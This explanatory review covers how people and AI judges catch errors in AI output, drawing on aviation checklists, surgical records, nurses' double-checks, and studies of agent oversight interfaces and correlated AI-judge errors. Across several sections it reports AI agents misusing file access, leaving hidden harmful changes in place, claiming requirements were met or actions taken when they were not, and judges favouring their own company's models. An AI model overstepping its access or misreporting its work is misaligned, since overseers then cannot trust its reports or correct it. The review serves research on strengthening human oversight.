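*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files or having flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had switched on a setting that stops the agent from asking. In 31, the approval request didn't include enough information for the user to make a good decision.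 Some reports involved both problems.

Approving a request without reading it and switching requests off are different problems. Someone who has switched them off has decided, perhaps reasonably, that the requests aren't worth hundreds of interruptions. Reading more carefully also wouldn't have helped much when the request was uninformative. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that can run anything hidden in the file it names.

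Because the researchers collected only reports of problems, they can't say how often automatic approval leads to harm or how many cases a careful reviewer would have prevented. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to the problem in 168 of the reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs it contributed in 218, so user review was seldom the only thing that went wrong.

Letting people set rules in advance would reduce approval requests, but it may not make people safer. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than asking people to approve each action or having an AI model review it. People set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

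Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them together. The system interrupts the work to ask for permission only when a file is sensitive, because nobody can undo a password leak. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user, and agents succeeded as often as before (99%). The researchers hid harmful side effects in another 11 tasks, and the agents detected and reversed them in eight. In the other three, the agents treated the changes as part of the task and left them in the final batch for the user to find.

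## Do written checklists make reviewers check every criterion?

Written checklists don't make reviewers check every criterion. A checklist saves reviewers from having to remember the criteria, but they can still tick a box without comparing the output with the criterion. The programmers who missed silent defects could reopen the full list of requirements at any time. Pilots and surgical teams have used checklists for much longer, and researchers have observed how they use them.

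### Pilots who answer without looking

On an airliner, one pilot usually reads out each checklist item, and the other looks at the relevant switch or display and replies. The crew has already set the controls from memory, so the list is a second check. For *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and searched accident and incident records.

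Pilots often gave the correct reply as soon as they heard a checklist item, without checking whether it was true. Some read out several items together and got several replies at once. On some night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but left the light off, so the crew must have gone through the list from memory.

Answering a checklist item without checking it can be fatal. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth without its flaps extended. On the cockpit recording, one officer called "flaps" and another replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" less than a second later, which left almost no time to look.

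Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the value they see, because it is too easy to say "checked" without looking. But the Delta reply was already in that form, and the officer, who knew what the answer should be, could give it without looking. A pharmacist who knows the approved dose could likewise write "every 12 hours" beside edit 17 without reading the edit. Copying down the edit's own wording, "twice a day", would be safer because the pharmacist can't know it in advance.

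In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) measured how common these habits were, which Degani and Wiener had not set out to do. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights and noted every departure from procedure he could see, however minor. He recorded 194 in the use of checklists, or about three per flight. In 43 cases, a pilot replied without looking, replied before looking, or said an item was correct when it wasn't. In another 17, a pilot ran the checklist from memory. Crews corrected only 28 of the 194.

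Even so, pilots used their checklists properly most of the time. One airline's checklists had 197 items and replies per flight, and pilots could make several kinds of error on each, so Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1% of opportunities. Someone reviewing AI output probably won't do as well, because airline pilots train with their checklists, work in pairs, and can usually check a switch at a glance. Berman's count is rough, because he judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads.

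A reviewer can also look at an item and still miss an error. Dismukes and Berman describe "looking without seeing", in which a pilot glances at a switch that was in the right position on many earlier flights and perceives it as correct when it isn't. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said this had happened to them. The pharmacist is at similar risk, because nearly all the leaflet's comparisons show no error.

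Degani and Wiener suggest pointing at each control while checking it. A pharmacist could likewise point at the dose in the approved text and then at the dose in the edit. Degani and Wiener also recommend splitting up long checklists (one had 76 items) and putting the most critical items first, because an interruption becomes more likely as the list goes on. These suggestions are sensible, but neither study tested them.

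### Ticks in the hospital record

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Surgical teams are supposed to go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations in one Danish operating room with the ticks in the patients' records. Staff had ticked 89% of the 28 items in the records, but the video showed that they completed 47%.

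| Checklist item | Operations with the item ticked | Operations with the item spoken at the right stage |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity before the incision | 45 | 45 |
| Count needles, instruments and sponges | 42 | 15 |
| Introduce the team | 43 | 3 |
| Confirm that the surgical field is sterile | 40 | 0 |

These figures overstate how much work the staff left undone, because the researchers recorded an item as completed only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. Staff counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often earlier than the checklist required. They also checked the anaesthesia machine without announcing it.

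Still, the ticks did not reliably show whether the team had gone through the list. The records show a final check for 42 operations, but the video shows one for only 36. In 31 operations, staff ticked the same 12 of the 15 pre-anaesthesia items. One of those items was that all essential scans were on display, but the video shows someone mentioning this in only one of the 45 operations. A pharmacy that audits its reviews by looking for completed checklists could be misled in the same way.

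Unreliable records may help explain why researchers disagree about whether the checklist saves lives. Møller and colleagues cite several studies in which deaths and complications fell after hospitals adopted the checklist. But Urbach and colleagues compared 101 Ontario hospitals before and after adoption and found no effect on deaths or complications, although the hospitals reported using the checklist 98% of the time. Critics objected that the hospitals had reported their own use, that staff had received no formal training, and that three months before and after adoption was too short a period to compare. If actual use was closer to what the Danish video showed, the study mainly tested the effect of ordering staff to use the checklist, whether or not they did.

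*Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, by van Klei and colleagues, supports this interpretation. Deaths fell when teams completed the checklist (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70) but not when they left it incomplete (odds ratio 1.09, 0.78 to 1.52). However, teams may be more likely to complete the checklist when the patient is stable and they have plenty of time, and those patients are less likely to die anyway.

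### Being told what to look for

In one code review experiment, a simple instruction helped reviewers more than a checklist did. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code that contained two security flaws. One group got no special instructions, and the other three were told that the researchers were interested in security. One of those three also got a standard security checklist, and another got a shorter list tailored to the code and its flaws.

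People who were told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the flaws. Neither checklist led to a significant further improvement. The researchers had asked people to work through every item and warned them about any they left unmarked, so people probably didn't ignore the list. They may have marked items without examining the code properly, or the instruction to focus on security may already have given them most of the help they needed.

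The instruction had an advantage because it named the kind of problem the researchers had planted. Telling the pharmacist to look for missing warnings would probably help with criterion 2, but it might draw attention away from the doses. The experiment can't show whether such an instruction distracts reviewers from other kinds of problems, because both planted flaws concerned security.

Another experiment tested whether checklists help by reducing cognitive load. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves gave 70 people simple and complex code to review, either unaided, with an ordinary checklist or with a guided checklist. The guided checklist covered the code one part at a time and showed only the items relevant to that part.

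The guided checklist seemed to help with the short review, and the ordinary checklist with one of the two longer reviews. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons that a guided checklist gets in the way of the reviewer's own approach in complex tasks. But the differences between the checklists are tentative, because most participants were new to code review and found few defects with or without a list. People who reported a higher cognitive load also tended to find more defects, perhaps because they were trying harder. This makes it hard to argue that a checklist works by making the task feel easier.

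### A list that arrives already ticked

Software can fill in the checklist for AI output before the reviewer sees it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research tool in which an AI agent browses the web to complete tasks.

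The first study used the tool's existing interface, which shows a long log of the agent's steps. Participants found the log repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. In one task, they asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six participants noticed.

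For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short explanation of the answer that cited linked screenshots. The third was a list of requirements, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged three answers with each kind of summary, and two of the three answers were wrong. On some tasks, saying there wasn't enough information also counted as correct.

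| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The evidence that the list works best is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the list beat the flowchart by only six judgements. Each summary also came with its own tasks, and the list may have had easier ones. People spent about two minutes longer with the list and went back to the full log more often, so they may have done better because they checked more.

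The flowchart's poor result is easier to explain. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An agent can, for example, open the right website, look up the price, and still copy the wrong number.

In the final study, the researchers combined the list with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each requirement also linked to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

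People took 230 seconds on average to reject wrong answers with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. Their overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

That small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. People rejected two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface, but they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. These counts can be worked out from the reported confidence averages.

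The effect on confidence is more worrying. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Average confidence, ordinary log | Average confidence, new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary log, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so low confidence would have done little to help a team choose which work to recheck. But these averages include only 11 missed errors for each interface, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero.

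Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong, so a tick was not independent confirmation of the answer. People also saw the ticks before forming their own judgement, much as the teachers in Greece saw a suggested mark before choosing one.

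The study can't prove that the ticks were responsible, because the new interface also added highlights, links and a summary. People could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

A safer design might keep the requirements and the links to evidence but leave the boxes blank for the reviewer. For the leaflet, the software could show each warning in the approved text beside the matching passage in the new version, without stating that the warning had been kept. It could still flag anything it failed to find, which several participants said they wanted. The researchers didn't test a version with blank boxes.

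### When the criteria change during the review

To write a complete checklist, people also need to know what they want before they see the output. In Grunde-McLaughlin's first study, they often didn't. Some participants added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they saw the result. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied from day to day. The three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Nobody could have put that choice on a checklist without already knowing that prices varied.

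Researchers call this change in people's standards "criteria drift". It can improve a list by adding something its author didn't foresee, but it can also lower the standard. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. That is reasonable when choosing dinner, but a pharmacist can't accept five of six warnings, because criterion 2 requires all of them.

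Changing the checklist halfway through also means the reviewer checked the earlier work against a different list. Suppose the pharmacist reaches edit 25 and realises that criterion 7, on plain wording, should rule out the word "anticoagulant". The pharmacist then has to recheck the first 24 edits, which takes four minutes at ten seconds each. Reviewers can reduce this rework by trying the list on five edits and revising it before starting the full review.

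### One criterion at a time

Checking one criterion per pass eases the load on working memory and spares reviewers from looking for different targets at once. It also makes skipped comparisons easier to notice. A pharmacist who checks everything in one pass has to keep track of 320 comparisons, but one who checks only for missing warnings just has to remember which edit comes next, so the check is much easier to resume after a phone call.

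None of these studies tested separate passes on text. The eightfold improvement in Braz's experiment is encouraging, since those reviewers had one kind of problem to look for. But dividing up a review doesn't always help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* found that people caught no more defects when a code change was split into smaller, self-contained parts. That experiment divided the code, not the criteria, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of separate passes.

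By the earlier estimate, eight separate passes would also take longer than a single pass, about 77 minutes instead of 53. The pharmacist could use the extra 23 minutes to make 140 more comparisons at ten seconds each. Someone who makes 60% of the comparisons in a single pass skips only 128, so going back to make those would be quicker than rereading every edit eight times. Separate passes are worth the extra time only if they lead people to make comparisons they would otherwise skip, or to make comparisons more accurately.

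Suppose they do, and the pharmacist makes every comparison while still recognising 90% of the violations examined. The average number found rises from 2.2 of the leaflet's four violations to 3.6, and the review takes 77 minutes instead of the incomplete review's 32, or about half an hour more for each extra violation found. If a missed violation does as much harm as losing ten hours of work, as in the earlier example, the extra time is easily justified. If separate passes raised the share of comparisons made only to 80%, each extra violation would take about 47 minutes to find, which would still be worthwhile.

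If software checks the lengths and fixed phrases, the pharmacist needs only four passes instead of eight, for doses, warnings, new advice and plain wording. These would take about 37 minutes at ten seconds per comparison, or 50 if each check for a missing warning takes 30 seconds. Both are less than the 53 minutes for checking all eight criteria by hand in one pass. The pharmacist should check plain wording last, in case an interruption cuts the review short.

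The pharmacist could also start the pass for warnings from the approved text instead of the edits. If that text contains 12 warnings, the pharmacist can list them, look for each one in the finished leaflet, and copy its wording onto the list. At 30 seconds per warning, this takes six minutes instead of the 20 needed to check all 40 edits for omissions. A deleted warning leaves a blank line on the list.

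## Does a second reviewer or an AI assistant catch what the first reviewer misses?

A second check helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30% of violations and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of violations get past both (0.3 × 0.3). Real pairs can do much worse, because colleagues influence each other and AI systems often fail on the same items.

### How shared misses add up

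When both reviewers have the same miss rate m, the share of violations that gets past both is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. At a miss rate of 30%, a φ of 0.4 raises the share from 9% to 17%.

Two reviewers can miss the same violations because they share a blind spot. Suppose neither can recognise 20% of the violations, perhaps because both learned from the same outdated guidance, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall, and together they miss about 21%.

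Reviewers may also relax because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. If each relaxes enough to miss 55% of violations, about 30% get past both, which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone. Having two people search together was among the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments on rare targets.

The pharmacist in the leaflet example skips 40% of the comparisons and catches 54% of the violations. A second pharmacist who skips and catches at the same rates would raise the total caught to 79%, or about 3.2 of the four violations, if the two pharmacists' misses were unrelated. If both skipped the same comparisons, such as those that require opening the approved text, the total would rise only to 59%, or 2.4 of the four.

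Two pharmacists could instead take four criteria each. If they made all 320 comparisons, they would find 3.6 violations on average, with fewer comparisons than the 384 in two incomplete reviews of all eight criteria. But if each still skipped 40% of their comparisons, they would find only 2.2 violations, the same as one pharmacist working alone, because neither would check what the other skipped.

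A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer objects to 5% of acceptable edits and one objection is enough to reject an edit, the pair could reject nearly 10% of them. Requiring both to object would avoid most of these false alarms, but a violation would then get through whenever either reviewer missed it.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the details without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

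Independent checks are rare, even where double-checking is routine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked about 94% of these, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent.

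Where policy required a double-check, errors were about as common with one as without (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nearly all of the checks were primed, so this result provides little evidence about independent checks.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it, and errors were less common among those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). A nurse who chooses to ask for a check may have a specific doubt that a colleague can resolve. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in general. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

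The wider evidence is limited. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated only three as good quality. One of these, an observational study of adult inpatients, found lower odds of an error with double-checking (odds ratio 0.44, 0.27 to 0.72).

In another study, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in a simulation. With a single check, 9% of nurses caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug. With a double-check, the figures were 33% and 100%. That is better than the 17% and 79% expected from two nurses checking independently at the single-check rates. But nurses double-checked insulin and single-checked midazolam, a sedative, and they may take more care with insulin anyway. The experiment also involved only 43 pairs of nurses.

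Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible, since double-checking could work when nurses do it independently but fail in practice because they rarely do.

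Double-checks fail in much the same way as single reviews. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could have stopped before the drug reached the patient, but didn't. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but missed it. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, hospital staff performed a median of only one of the seven items in a double-check. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did.

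Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow double-checking rules. Ten of the studies examined what affects adherence. Nurses cited interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check was unnecessary. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to make independent checks feasible.

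In an independent check of the leaflet, a second pharmacist would get the edits, the criteria and the approved text, but not the first pharmacist's notes. Both would record their decisions before comparing them. If the first pharmacist wrote "I've checked the doses, but could you have a quick look?", the second check would be primed rather than independent.

### How an AI assistant can hide its own errors

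People who answer questions with an AI's help can match their usual overall accuracy and still correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions, drawn from eight datasets, asked people to check facts, solve puzzles, or judge whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task.

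Three people answered each question without help, and three others answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three.

In one kind of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in them to discourage people from just accepting the model's top answer. In the other kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these answers and had to supply any that were missing.

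People's overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with its suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%.

The table shows how both results can be true. It converts the paper's percentages into approximate counts for every 1,000 questions.

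| Help | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | People right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| Sonnet's suggestions | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With Sonnet's help, people gained 48 correct answers on questions that Sonnet got right and lost 56 on questions that it got wrong. The totals nearly cancel out, but the losses matter more in a review because a reviewer improves the AI's output only by correcting its errors. The number of such corrections fell by about 44%.

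Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also listed, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one example, an AI gave a user health information that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help recognised this as deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions said it wasn't, even though the correct reading was listed.

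Gemini's smaller questions were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused as unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions and 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions.

Both kinds of assistance did raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when treating groups differently is appropriate. But on a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. That comparison puts the assistant at a disadvantage, because it couldn't search the web, while the version of Sonnet that answered alone could.

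The study doesn't prove that the assistance caused these differences. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers separately and have no record of assigning people to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The participants weren't professional reviewers either. Still, the same pattern appeared with two different assistants, and it matches what happened when teachers saw a suggested mark before choosing their own.

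People were useful because their errors differed from the AI's. The correlation φ between human and AI errors was 0.41 when people worked without assistance, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted people would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, but nobody always knows this. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between human and AI answers automatically in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. On average, the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate source.

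### Showing evidence without a verdict

The best case for AI assistance comes from a Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people recruited online checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People working without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

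But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for all the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of assistance. When people saw the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. With this kind of help for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

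As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. A one-afternoon trial could therefore make an assistant look more useful than it would be after a month.

The arrangement also means that nobody reviews the answers the AI is confident about, even when they are wrong. The reported percentages imply roughly 125 such errors, which better assistance for the reviewers couldn't have corrected. They made up about 60% of the errors that remained when people reviewed the uncertain sentences without help.

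### Do AI judges correct one another?

Teams often use a language model, called an AI judge, to score or approve another AI's output. Adding more judges helps little because they make many of the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

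k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges a team added, the result would never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in 1,000. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. However, Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, which may favour human judges.

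The same problem occurs when models score work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a cheaper kind of AI judge. The combined verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of these may have been mistakes in the answer key, but the judges' agreement couldn't reveal which ones.

An AI judge may also make the same errors as the model whose work it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. This made less accurate models look better than they were, and the effect was sometimes strongest for models from the judge's own company. A pharmacy may therefore learn little when an AI checks its own edits and approves them.

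*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows that adding judges has limits and that a different kind of check is valuable. The study used records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri inserted one fault into each of 416 copies of correct records and asked six AI judges to assess the originals and the copies.

The main measure was how much more often a judge flagged the faulty copy than the original. The best judge scored 0.81, and all six combined scored about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to overlap in the judges' errors. But a rule-based checker made very different errors from the judges.

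| Fault | Number | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
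| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the faults. One or the other caught every case of every kind of fault except misreported values, so the dozen or so faults that escaped both must all have been misreported values. If the rules and the judges missed faults independently, about 12 would escape both (30% of 65% of 60). Adding a rule-based checker therefore helped far more than adding five more judges. However, the faults were artificial and the models fairly small, and stronger judges may miss different faults.

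### Dividing the criteria

Ordinary software can check the leaflet's length limits and fixed phrases, but it will miss any violation that nobody wrote a rule for. Ghafouri's checker caught every fault of five types but none of the wrong codes. Similarly, a search for the medicine's brand names would miss any name that wasn't on the list. The pharmacist can reduce this risk by testing the rules on old leaflets with known violations.

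An AI could help the pharmacist check doses, warnings and new advice by finding the relevant lines in the approved text and placing them beside each edit. Jain and colleagues' results favour this over having the AI give a verdict. The pharmacist could still misread a line, or overlook a warning that the AI failed to retrieve. Starting from a complete list of the approved warnings would make it easier to notice when the AI has missed one.

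An AI judge's verdicts are more useful when it can see the evidence as well as the answer. When Ghafouri's judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't detect faults that left the answer unchanged. Seeing the hospital system's responses helped greatly. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made misreported values harder to detect. A judge of the leaflet should therefore get the approved text, but probably not the editing AI's assurance that the meaning is unchanged.

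An AI may not use the evidence it has. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures come from an AI's analysis, and because the sample included only failures, they don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. Wang and colleagues recommend using independent judges and fixing the requirements at the start of the task.

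AI judges may be least reliable at catching omissions. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which AI judges of clinical notes could detect added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. Human reviewers also tend to miss omissions, so a deleted warning could easily get past both.

Despite these problems, an AI's verdict can be better than nothing. Suppose an AI judge misses 15% of the leaflet's violations, while the pharmacist misses 46%. A pharmacist who only followed the AI's verdicts would miss a third as many violations as one working alone. If both checked everything and their misses were unrelated, only 7% of violations would get past both. But if their misses coincided as much as human and AI errors did in Shi and colleagues' study, about 14% would, barely less than the 15% the AI misses alone.

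False alarms would be manageable in a single leaflet. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of cases were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right. At a similar rate, an AI that checked all 320 comparisons might raise about a dozen warnings, three or four of them correct. The pharmacist could examine them all in a few minutes, but would have to avoid assuming that everything else was safe.

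Some decisions should stay with a person, including whether a layperson could follow the wording and whether "twice a day" is close enough to "every 12 hours". Reviewers making these decisions will sometimes skip a comparison or disagree in good faith about the standard. A second pharmacist can help catch skipped comparisons, but the team has to settle disagreements by making the criterion clearer.

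If the pharmacy uses AI verdicts, the pharmacist should follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice to decide on each edit before seeing the AI's verdict, and then re-examine any edit on which the two verdicts differ. A colleague should also recheck a random sample of the edits that both the pharmacist and the AI passed, since comparing the two verdicts can't reveal an error that both made.
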